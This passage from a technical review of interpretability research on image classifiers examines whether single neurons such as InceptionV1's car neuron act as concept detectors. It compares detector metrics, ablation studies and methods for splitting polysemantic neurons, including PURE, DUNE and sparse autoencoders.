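These explanations all assume that a feature is a direction, so a stronger activation along it means more of the same feature. Black, Sharkey and colleagues question this assumption in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). When they scaled up one layer's hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, without changing their direction, the network classified the photograph as a cheetah. In a network without ReLUs and biases, scaling would not have changed the ranking of the categories.

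Each later ReLU is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off, the remaining layers amount to one linear calculation plus constants. The activations that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, called a polytope, and crossing a side switches a neuron on or off. The same direction can therefore have different effects in different regions. In the pentagon with a bias of −0.31, the car direction produces a car output at a strength of 1 but none at 0.2.

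Black and colleagues also found mixed neurons in a version of InceptionV1, including one in mixed5a that responds to dog noses and metal poles. They report that polytopes can pick out regions of activation space with a single meaning, which directions can't do in general, and that the boundaries between regions tend to fall where the meaning changes. In mixed4d, a dog neuron could activate equally for a photograph of a dog and one of a car, but the two photographs would switch on different later neurons and so fall in different regions.

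That is true of any network that classifies both photographs correctly, because its later neurons have to respond differently to dogs and cars, so it doesn't show that regions are a better way to describe what mixed4d represents. Regions are also harder to work with. The input to mixed5a has 40,768 dimensions, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues consider modifying the idea of features as directions instead of abandoning it, for example by specifying the range of activations in which a direction keeps its meaning. For the car signal in mixed4d, that range would have to exclude activations too weak to exceed the next layer's thresholds.

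### What each explanation predicts

The explanations that concern shared neurons lead to different expectations about retraining InceptionV1, especially with more channels in mixed4d.

| Cause of sharing | Features that should share neurons | Effect of a wider layer |
|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | Features that rarely coincide, such as cars and dogs | Cars get their own neuron, unless new features take up the space |
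| Chance at the start of training | Different ones each time training starts from new random weights | Doubling the width roughly halves the number of mixed neurons |
| Redundancy against noise | Any, with several interchangeable copies | Copies remain as long as the noise does |
| Merging of correlated features | Features that usually coincide, such as wheels and windscreens | Merged features separate |

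If a wider mixed4d had a neuron for cars alone, either a lack of space or chance collisions could explain the sharing in the original network. Repeating the training from several random starting points would be more informative. If cars shared neurons with dogs every time, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If cars shared with dogs in one network and with furniture in the next, a lack of space could still be the reason for sharing, but the particular pairing would be accidental. Another test would be to add many photographs of dogs inside cars to the training data, since under superposition sharing a neuron between the two should then cause more errors.

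No published study seems to have done any of this for the car circuit. The best-known match between the toy model and a vision model is that InceptionV1 has more mixed neurons in its later layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers represent rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges, and rarer features share neurons more. But researchers had already noticed the trend, so the model explains it after the fact. Gupta and Kumar found a similar trend in ResNet-50, but it is weak support because multifaceted neurons could also produce it.

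Superposition should also make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause a wrong answer, because interference gives an attacker many features that each slightly affect the target. In the toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training on such attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input. If image classifiers behave the same way, a version of InceptionV1 trained to resist attacks should have fewer mixed neurons, and might have a car neuron in mixed4d. Shi and colleagues list studies from 2025 and 2026 that use superposition to explain adversarial vulnerability, but Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that there are also good explanations that don't involve it. Finding fewer mixed neurons after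 such training would therefore support the superposition hypothesis without ruling out the others.

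## What a neuron must do to count as a car detector

Calling a neuron a "car detector" implies three things: that cars activate it, that little else does, and that the network uses it to recognize cars. Recall, the share of car images that activate the neuron, measures the first. Precision, the share of activating images that show cars, measures the second. The third concerns the neuron's causal role, which researchers usually test by removing the neuron and checking how the network's answers change. Researchers who tested different claims have disagreed about whether car detectors exist.

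### One neuron with many scores

Suppose a researcher runs 50,000 photographs through a network, and 1,000 of them show cars. A neuron's activation exceeds a chosen threshold on 600 of the cars and on 900 other photographs, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 40%. But the 100 photographs that activate it most all show cars, so someone who looked only at those would think it was a perfect car detector.

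Published studies use several other measures, and they disagree widely about this neuron.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among the top 100 | 100 / 100 | 1.00 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | (mean for cars − mean for others) / (mean for cars + mean for others) | about 0.94 |
| Recall | 600 / 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Informedness | recall − share of other photographs above the threshold = 0.60 − 900 / 49,000 | 0.58 |
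| Precision at the threshold | 600 / 1,500 | 0.40 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 600 / (1,000 + 900) | 0.32 |

The CCMAS figure holds if the neuron outputs 0 for photographs below the threshold and has the same average activation for the cars and the other photographs above it. The score is high because the neuron outputs 0 for 48,100 photographs without cars, which lowers the mean for "others".

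Precision also depends on how common cars are in the test. If only 100 of the 50,000 photographs showed cars, and the neuron responded to the same share of photographs with cars and the same share without them as before, its precision would be about 6%. If half the photographs showed cars, it would be about 97%. Recall and informedness would stay the same.

A neuron such as 4c:447 has 196 activations per photograph, one for each cell of its grid, and a researcher has to turn them into a single number. Some studies use the peak and others the average, and these can rank photographs differently. A small car that produces an activation of 5 in four cells and 0 in the rest gives an average of only 0.1. A faint activation of 0.2 in every cell gives a higher average, though its peak is 25 times lower.

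ImageNet's labels also cause errors because each photograph has only one category. If a car neuron correctly responds to a car in a photograph labelled "parking meter", the response is counted as a false alarm.

### Matching units to labelled pixels

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported that a network trained only to classify scenes had developed units that detect objects. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured this on a larger scale by comparing the regions where each unit is active with regions that people had labelled. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. They counted a unit as active wherever its activation exceeded a threshold, set for each unit so that 0.5% of all positions passed. They then enlarged the map of active positions to the size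 of the photograph and calculated its intersection over union (IoU) with each concept: the number of pixels in both the active and the labelled region, divided by the number in either. They labelled the unit with its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

That is a low bar. IoU is related to precision P and recall R, both measured in pixels, by

1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1

so a unit can pass with a precision and a recall of just under 8% each. It could earn the label "car" while missing most car pixels and being active mostly on other things.

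But the fixed threshold also keeps good units from scoring highly. If a concept fills 2% of the pixels, a unit that is active at only 0.5% of them can't score above 0.25, even if it is never active on anything else. If the concept fills less than 0.02% of the pixels, the unit's score can't reach 0.04, because the active region is more than 25 times too large. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best units shown had an IoU of only 30%, and that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Some of those poor results may come from the threshold. The paper is still right that matching pixels doesn't show whether a unit plays any part in recognizing the concept.

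Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 image regions that activated a unit most and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For units that people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Because raters saw only the strongest activations, their approval is evidence of precision at high activations but not of recall.

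*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, follows individual units while a version of AlexNet learns to classify scenes. Unit 74 matched roads before it matched cars. It may have kept responding to roads more weakly, which a threshold at the top 0.5% could easily hide. In a separate check with looser thresholds, a unit for paintings and one for horses both responded to the colour brown in general.

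The researchers also tested whether single units match more concepts than other directions do. They used a rotation, which loses no information, to replace the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network gives exactly the same answers, so a network can classify equally well with far fewer units that match a concept. This is better evidence for looking at single neurons than the earlier comparisons by eye, though it only shows that they match more concepts than random directions do.

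In another experiment, the researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 units. Many more concepts then had a matching unit, while accuracy changed by only about half a point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more. This fits the idea that concepts share neurons when a network has too few to give each concept its own. But a wider layer also gives every concept more chances to pass a lenient matching threshold, and removing the fully connected layers may have contributed to the increase.

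### How many units a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used the same images to compare the best single unit for a concept with a weighted combination of units. For every position they calculated

M = σ(Σ wₖ · [aₖ > Tₖ])

where the bracket is 1 if unit k exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A position counts as part of the concept if M is above ½. They fitted the weights wₖ separately for each concept.

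In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a weighted combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts at marking the right pixels, and for 88.1% at detecting whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. These percentages are less informative than they look, because a single unit is itself a combination with only one nonzero weight. A combination should therefore do worse only when the fitting goes wrong, and it did worse mostly on concepts with few examples or very small objects.

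When Fong and Vedaldi used only the units with the largest weights, marking a concept's pixels worked best with 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detecting whether a concept was present stopped improving by about 50 units for most kinds of concept. In this layer, a dozen or more units therefore typically carry a signal for an object, even if one of them matches the object well enough to be labelled with its name.

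They also looked beyond the strongest activations. For dogs and trains, the best single unit had no overlap with the object in many images that contained one, often because its activation never exceeded the threshold. These failures of recall only somewhat lower an IoU calculated over the whole collection, and they don't appear on a page of top-activating images.

The network may not use a combination of neurons even if that combination detects a feature well. The direction fitted to detect wheels was close to the directions for headlights, cars and roads, with cosine similarities of 0.66, 0.53 and 0.51. Such a readout may detect wheels partly from the road under them. A linear readout of cars from mixed4d could rely on roads in the same way.

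### The case against object detectors

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) concluded that there are none. They applied several measures to about 5,200 hidden units of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

Their main example is fc6.1199, a unit in a fully connected layer. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, well above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues had required for an object detector. But those 59 are less than 5% of the 1,241 monarch butterflies in the set, and 72 of the butterflies didn't activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold to the point of highest informedness, 0.82, includes most of the butterflies, but then roughly 99% of the photographs above the threshold show something else.

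Gale and colleagues call this 99% a false-alarm rate, but that term usually means the share of non-butterflies that exceed the threshold, which is at most about 12% here. Even 12% is a lot of photographs, because the set has 580 non-butterflies for every butterfly. When a test looks for something this rare, most of what it picks out will be wrong unless it almost never makes a mistake.

The unit also compares well with a well-known airplane detector used to argue the opposite view. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. In its last convolutional layer, they found units that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9%, although none of the training labels was "airplane". On ImageNet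 photographs, a threshold on the unit's peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of other images that stay below the threshold, so it equals (1 + informedness) / 2. The airplane unit therefore has an informedness of about 0.71, lower than the butterfly unit's 0.82. If the airplane unit makes both kinds of error at the same rate, only about 1% of the ImageNet photographs above its threshold would show airplanes. Bau and colleagues call it an object detector, but Gale and colleagues say the butterfly unit is not one. The networks and images differ, but the two groups disagree mostly about how high to set the standard.

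Gale and colleagues admit that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, and suggest a moderate standard. A detector should have some threshold at which it produces more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The invented car neuron fails at its current threshold because it has 600 hits and 400 misses but 900 false alarms. A higher threshold that left 450 cars and 200 other photographs would give more hits than false alarms, but the neuron would then miss 550 cars. The standard is sensible as long as cars are about as common in the test images as in the images the network will be used on.

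The study's evidence against CCMAS is stronger. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9, so most units can look selective by this measure. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common category among the photographs that activated it most.

The results closest to the car neuron concern buses. *Network Dissection* and its follow-up covered GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and matched 25 units in the layer corresponding to mixed4e to buses. This copy of the network was trained separately, so its unit numbers don't match those in the network containing the car neuron. Gale and colleagues tested the 25 units on 100,000 photographs, of which 300 showed buses. The unit with the highest IoU had no buses among the 100 photographs that activated it most. The best unit had 58, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. All 25 units were more active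 on average for buses than for other photographs, so they carry information about buses, but none reaches Zhou and colleagues' 75% threshold.

A similar test of 4c:447 would have to combine ImageNet's ten or so car categories, because even a perfect car neuron that responded equally to all of them would have a precision of only about 10% for sports cars. The researcher would also have to decide in advance whether buses and vans count as cars.

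### Removing a unit

High recall and precision don't show that the network uses the neuron. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) removed units and compared the loss of accuracy with the units' class selectivity, measured by the index that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS. In networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of the correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and may even be harmful.

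Earlier ablation experiments measured accuracy over all categories together, which can hide a lot of damage. If removing a car neuron lowered accuracy by 20 points in each of ten car categories, accuracy over ImageNet's 1,000 categories would fall by only 0.2 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured categories separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They found that removing one unit tends to lower accuracy significantly in a few categories, and that the unit's selectivity predicts this damage reasonably well. Gains in other categories can cancel the loss in overall accuracy, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes in a review of these experiments.

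In 2020, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts, then removed whole groups of units.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 categories (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
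| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Feucht and Bau (2024) report in *Neuron Interpretation* that removing the snow unit alone reduced accuracy by 9 to 10 points. Across categories, removing a category's 20 most important units left accuracy for that category at 53.0% on average.

This is good evidence that a few units can carry most of what the network uses for one category. It is weaker evidence about labels, because the researchers selected units by how much damage removing them caused and only then looked at what they matched. To test the label "car", a researcher would choose a neuron by its label, predict which categories the network would recognize less well without it, and compare the damage with that from removing other neurons. The network may also have kept some information about ski resorts despite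 scores near 50%. If the removal only stopped it from ever answering "ski resort", it would get every ski resort wrong and every other scene right, which also averages 50%.

None of the four units is a ski resort detector, which helps to explain the result of Morcos and colleagues. A unit can be important because many categories share it. For example, a wheel detector has low selectivity for any one category because it responds to cars, buses and bicycles, but removing it could make the model worse at recognising all three.

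Redundancy also complicates ablation, since removing one of several copies of a signal changes little. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that this makes ablations of single units misleading, and mention an experiment in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity does help. They also argue that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, so they tested this by adding a penalty on class selectivity to the training loss. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes their finding that networks don't need class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. The 2023 study added that selectivity matters during the early epochs of training.

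These results don't settle the causal role of 4c:447, because InceptionV1 may depend on its car neuron even if another network can do without one. Only ablating the neuron in InceptionV1 could show whether it does.

### Predicting what a neuron responds to

People can also test a unit without naming what it detects. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes a large experiment of this kind by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023). Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The unit's score is the share of participants who chose correctly, which would be about half if they were all guessing.

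This test favours units whose behaviour people can predict, and helping people predict behaviour is one purpose of a label. But the invented car neuron would do very well despite its 400 misses and 900 false alarms, because its nine strongest images would all show cars, and a participant choosing between a car and a tree would pick the car. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could also pass if both appeared among the nine images.

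Gale and colleagues had asked people a harder question about AlexNet, showing them 100 optimized images for a unit at once and asking whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3% of the output units, which training assigns to categories. For unit 183 in that convolutional layer, everyone saw a common object, and people said "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a retriever, but computer monitors had the highest mean activation of any category. The use of optimized images may explain part of the gap between the two experiments, since Klindt and colleagues report that people consistently do worse with them than with natural images.

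The experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues cost $12,000, so Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with LPIPS, an image similarity measure that compares the activations two images produce in an image classifier. They defined a unit's interpretability as the average similarity among its five most activating images. LPIPS-based judgments matched human ones moderately well on early layers of ResNet-50, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match was worse on later layers, so they limited their main analysis to an early one.

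In that layer, they compared the 256 neurons with directions found by K-means, which sorts the images' activations into clusters and uses each cluster's centre as a direction. The directions' top images were more alike than the neurons'. The directions were also more predictable in a computer version of the guessing game, including when the new images activated the neuron or direction less strongly, although accuracy fell for both as the game got harder.

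Together with the rotation experiment, this suggests that single neurons are better than random directions but worse than well-chosen ones. The comparison with well-chosen directions is less certain. Clustering groups images with similar activations, which in an early layer probably look alike, so the method may partly guarantee this result. The advantage was also largest for similarity of colour and smallest for similarity of category, and a car detector has to respond to a category. We would need to test the middle layers of InceptionV1 to know whether they contain a better direction for cars.

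### How far the Polysemanticity Index is validated

Precision and recall measure how well a neuron fits one label, so they don't tell a noisy car neuron from one that also detects cats. Gupta and Kumar designed their Polysemanticity Index, which scores how a channel's top patches cluster, for that second kind of neuron. The index multiplies three scores. To correct each one for chance, they compare the raw score X with scores from randomized data, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

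X̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (X − μ) / σ

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a channel with no structure gets an index of 0.5³ = 0.125. Only a channel whose three scores are all high gets an index close to 1.

Gupta and Kumar first checked whether real channels score higher than randomized data. A real channel would score higher about 99% of the time in the last block of ResNet-50, and 94% of the time in the block before it. This shows that the patches have some structure, but the patches of multifaceted neurons have some too. The cluster score alone separated real from randomized data perfectly, which is hard to explain because the randomized copies are only rotated and so have the same clusters.

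The naming score also doesn't compare one cluster's phrase with another's. It only measures how much better each cluster's best phrase fits than its second best, so two clusters that both match "dog" very clearly could get a high score for distinctness.

The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches per channel instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.42, and with 10 patches the correlation fell to 0.21. Replacing the model that matches patches to phrases gave naming scores that correlated with the old ones at 0.21. A list of the most polysemantic channels therefore depends heavily on settings that have nothing to do with the network.

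The patch replacements are the index's best support, but they covered only 10 channels, all with high scores, so they can't show that the index distinguishes polysemantic channels from others. It is also puzzling that inserting a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered the activation, since that cluster also came from the 50 patches that activate the channel most. The patch may have clashed with its new surroundings, but a channel that detects two things should usually respond to both.

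Gupta and Kumar's index relies on the strongest activations, so it would miss a weak car signal in a dog neuron. This is its main limitation for the car circuit, and they acknowledge that their method may overlook polysemanticity at moderate activations. For now, the index is a reasonable way to pick channels for closer inspection, but not to count how many are polysemantic.

It also provides little evidence about current vision models, since ResNet-50 dates from the mid-2010s. The 2025 study of CLIP by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues examined a newer kind of model, but also assessed neurons only by their strongest activations. No known study from 2025 or 2026 reports recall, precision and an ablation for the same vehicle neuron in a newer model.

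A fairer test of the index would use small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, adapted to produce images, where the researcher knows which features each neuron represents. Some neurons should represent one feature that takes several visual forms, and others should represent two unrelated features. If the index ranked the neurons with unrelated features higher, and still did so when the number of patches changed, its scores for real networks would be much more trustworthy.

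## Separating the car part of a mixed neuron from the rest

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is poor evidence of either, so researchers have looked for ways to separate the two responses. Some trace the neuron's inputs, assuming that information about cats and cars reaches it through different neurons in earlier layers. Others train a second network to find directions in the activations of the whole layer and study those instead of single neurons, hoping that one direction represents only cars.

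### Terriers and metal cylinders

Hamblin and colleagues used their pruning method to test whether a mixed neuron's responses come from one computation or two. They explain the idea with an imaginary filter that responds to both cats and cars. If cats and cars share some property that people overlook, the same connections produce both responses, so pruning can't remove one and keep the other. If the filter combines two separate features, each feature should have its own connections.

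The researchers looked for mixed neurons in the version of AlexNet trained with a sparsity penalty. For each neuron, they collected the 300 image patches that activated it most, with at most one patch per photograph, and recorded the whole layer's response to each patch. They then grouped these responses with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds tightly packed points, determines the number of groups automatically and leaves out points that don't fit any group. If a neuron's patches fell into clear groups, the rest of its layer responded differently to patches that all strongly activated that neuron. The algorithm rarely found more than two groups.

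Neuron 9 of the fifth convolutional layer had one group of images showing terrier faces and another showing metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues scored the network's kernels once on the terriers and once on the cylinders. They used each set of scores to build circuits of 70 sizes, from half of the relevant kernels down to 0.5%, and measured how much the neuron's activations differed from their original values.

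As the terrier circuit shrank, its response to cylinders broke down while its response to terriers stayed close to the original. The cylinder circuit's response to terriers broke down in the same way. The researchers compared the two circuits at the smallest size at which each kept its own activations within 15% of the original. Both seemed to use the same kernels in the first layer, which detects generic features such as edges, but they diverged in later layers.

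As a control, the researchers mixed the terrier and cylinder patches, split them at random into two halves, and built a circuit for each half. The two circuits overlapped heavily in every layer, and each worked about as well on the other half's patches as on its own. So the separation comes from the difference between terriers and cylinders, not just from using different photographs. The researchers repeated the analysis on a neuron that responds to monkey faces and written text.

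This is good evidence that the network isn't detecting a single hidden property, such as a wiry texture, in the same way in both kinds of patch, but much weaker evidence that the neuron has two unrelated meanings. When Hamblin and colleagues pruned their concentric circle detector for arcs at two different angles, the resulting circuits shared less than a tenth of their kernels, although both arcs are parts of a circle. InceptionV1's detectors for dog heads facing either way would presumably separate just as clearly, since different neurons feed them for left-facing and right-facing heads. Separate circuits show that a neuron has two routes of input, but a person still has to judge whether those routes detect two unrelated things or two views of the same thing.

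### Sorting a neuron's images by cause

Pruning starts with images that someone has already sorted. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) sorted images automatically and turned each group into a direction. They studied a layer with 2,048 channels near the end of InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most, grouped them by the activations of the whole layer, and averaged the activations within each group. This average, scaled to length 1, is the group's "concept vector".

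The method split neuron 35 into two concepts, apples and sports fields. Three more photographs showed a net-like pattern, but the method discards groups of fewer than five, so the description omits nets. The researchers had kept only 130 photographs per ImageNet category, and a larger collection might have included enough nets to form a third concept. They acknowledge that the results depend on the data used for clustering.

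The results also depend on how different two photographs must be to count as separate concepts. At the chosen threshold, neuron 1, which responds to underwater scenes, had one concept for general scenes, such as coral, and another for scuba divers. A higher threshold merged the two. O'Mahony and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting that users can adjust to the level of detail they want. This is a reasonable way to explore a layer, but it makes the number of concepts in a neuron partly the user's choice.

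Eight people tested the concepts by picking the odd image out of a set, and they were right every time. The odd image came from another concept vector with the same starting neuron, so the task could be as easy as finding a photo of a football pitch among photos of apples.

Grouping by the whole layer's activations has another weakness, because those activations reflect everything in the photograph. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, give the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two photographs can activate it for the same reason and still land far apart because one contains an airplane and the other a boat. PURE instead groups photographs by how much each neuron i in the layer below contributed to the activation of the chosen neuron k:

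Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the lower neuron's activation, and the derivative is the rate at which the chosen neuron's activation changes as Aᵢ changes. An airplane in the sky hardly affects these numbers unless the chosen neuron's activation depends on it.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this method, PURE, to the 100 photographs that most strongly activated each neuron in a late layer of three ResNets. They used k-means to sort each neuron's photographs into two groups, each defining a "virtual neuron". A new photograph goes to the group whose average contributions are closest to its own. When measured with CLIP, PURE's groups were more distinct than groups based on activations, and nearly as distinct as groups made using a strong image model given only the relevant part of each photograph.

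With the number of groups set to two, k-means splits every neuron in two, even one for a single concept such as coral. It split one neuron into lipstick and boars, which is the kind of result the method is meant to produce. It split another into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, though "white spots" might have been a better label for both groups.

A virtual neuron is also only a way of sorting images, and the network still has one neuron. Hesse and colleagues (2025) changed the network in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, replacing a mixed channel with several channels that each respond to one concept. This lets researchers study single channels again. However, the method needs labelled images and leaves a residual channel that nobody can interpret.

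### Dividing the weights

*DUNE* ("disentangling units with no error"; Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron without using labels. The parts add up exactly to the original neuron, so there is no residual. Robin Hesse worked on both methods.

An invented neuron that responds to both cats and cars illustrates the steps. Its inputs come from five neurons in the previous layer, which detect ears (weight 2), fur (1), wheels (2), windscreens (1) and bright discs (1). Its bias is −2. A cat's eyes and a car's headlights both appear as bright discs.

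DUNE runs a large set of photographs through the network and keeps the positions where the neuron is most active. In the main experiment, the researchers sampled two positions from each ImageNet training photograph and kept the top 400,000, about a sixth of those sampled. This set therefore includes much weaker activations than those in the top 100 images that O'Mahony and Dreyer used.

**Computing contributions.** For each position, DUNE multiplies every input by its weight:

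c = W ⊙ q

W is the neuron's list of weights, q is the list of activations in the previous layer, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With the inputs in the order given above, a cat's face has contributions of (2, 1, 0, 0, 1) and a car has (0, 0, 2, 1, 1). DUNE scales each list to Euclidean length 1, so that a faint car counts the same as a vivid one. This gives (0.82, 0.41, 0, 0, 0.41) for the cat and (0, 0, 0.82, 0.41, 0.41) for the car.

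HDBSCAN clusters the scaled lists, and DUNE averages each cluster, giving more weight to members that clearly belong to it. The user doesn't set the number of clusters. If HDBSCAN finds only one, DUNE doesn't split the neuron. In the invented example it finds two, which a person looking at the photographs would call "cat" and "car".

**Dividing the weights.** DUNE now considers each input separately. A set S of groups wins input j if its members all have clearly larger average contributions there than the groups outside it:

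ρ · min |rⱼ| in S > max |rⱼ| outside S

Here rⱼ is a group's average contribution from input j. The margin ρ lies between 0.05 and 1. For each neuron, DUNE picks the value that makes the parts respond most distinctly to their own groups. The winners share the input's weight equally. If there is no clear winner, all the parts share it.

The cat part gets the full weights for ears and fur, and the car part gets those for wheels and windscreens. Bright discs contribute equally to both groups, so each part gets 0.5. DUNE divides the bias according to the average share of the weights each part received, so here each part gets a bias of −1.

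| What the patch contains | Original sum | Cat part | Car part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat's face (ears, fur, discs) | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| A car (wheels, windscreen, discs) | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A bright disc and nothing else | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A fur coat | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In every row, the two parts add up to the original sum. The network has to add them before it applies the ReLU or another activation function. If it applied a ReLU to each part first, the cat's face would give 2.5 instead of 2.

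The exact sum is useful for studying a network without altering its answers. But it holds for any division of the weights, even a random one, so it isn't evidence that DUNE divided them correctly. That evidence has to come from what the parts respond to.

### Learned directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that Bozoukov trained on InceptionV1, starts from the whole layer instead of a single neuron. It rewrites the layer's activations x at one position as a sum of a few learned directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the standard equations:

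z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec z = Σ zᵢ dᵢ

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The encoder W_enc computes how active each learned direction is, and z lists the results. The columns dᵢ of the decoder W_dec are the directions, and x′ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes activity, with λ setting the balance between them.

The earlier example with three dog neurons and a car shows why the penalty helps. A car gives activations of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An SAE with a direction for each dog can reconstruct this perfectly by activating all three directions at 0.5, for a total penalty of 1.5λ. If it also has a car direction, which is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) when scaled to length 1, it can activate that direction alone at 0.87, and the penalty is only 0.87λ. Training therefore favours learning the car direction, although no neuron stands for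 cars. The SAE would also activate the car direction if all three dogs did appear together at half strength.

The penalty also causes errors, because setting a value slightly below the true amount reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. With λ = 0.2, the best value for the car is 0.77 instead of 0.87, and the reconstruction is too faint by the same proportion.

Bozoukov avoided the penalty by using a top-k SAE, which keeps the k most active directions at each position (he chose k = 32) and sets the others to zero. This design also reduces the number of directions that are never active, which can be a large share of an ordinary SAE. In one SAE he cites, only 12 million of the 34 million directions were ever active.

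### SAEs in InceptionV1

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied SAEs to five early layers, from the first convolution to mixed3b. The clearest case is neuron 359 of mixed3b, which Olah and colleagues had listed as a "double curve" detector because it responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented it mainly with three directions. Two each detected curves in a single orientation, but the third was again a double curve detector.

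Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a higher penalty. The double curve direction became weaker and the single curves became stronger, which supports her suspicion because the network had not changed. Someone who had trained only the SAE with the lowest penalty could have reported the double curve as a real feature.

The SAE also split other neurons into separate directions. Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorize neuron 44 in one of the first layers. The SAE decomposed it into several directions that respond to brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns. It split a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector in the same orientation.

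The SAEs also found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covers. Gorton checked these with drawn curves at a range of angles and radii, as Cammarata and colleagues had done for the neurons. The drawings are stronger evidence than a page of photographs because they show exactly which orientations each detector responds to. She describes the study as an early report and gives examples instead of measuring how often SAEs produce cleaner units.

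At first she trained on one branch of each mixed layer, assuming that a feature would stay in the branch whose window suits it best. A later experiment on all of mixed3b contradicted this. Even the most concentrated direction had only about 80% of its weight in the 5×5 branch, and many were spread widely. An SAE trained on one branch would capture only part of such a feature. The dog neurons that receive the car signal in mixed4d also lie in two branches.

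Bozoukov took this into account and trained SAEs on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, with 16 directions per channel, or 8,448 for mixed4d. His examples from mixed4d include directions for animals and for colours, with the colour directions mostly in the 1×1 branch. He doesn't report a direction for cars.

### Both strategies on the same model

DUNE's results allow a direct comparison between split neurons and learned directions. Bağcı and colleagues used DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer trained without labels. The model cuts a photograph into small squares and computes a list of activations for each. The researchers split the 768 neurons of its last layer into an average of about eight parts each, and trained SAEs with as many directions as there were parts.

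One measure of a unit's coherence is how similar DINOv2's representations are for the 100 images that activate the unit most. A second measure, SIM@1, also covers weaker activations. It assigns one concept to each unit, predicts the unit's activation on new images from how strongly that concept is present, and correlates the prediction with the real activation. Three vision-language models also compared pairs of units and chose the one whose nine most activating images had more in common.

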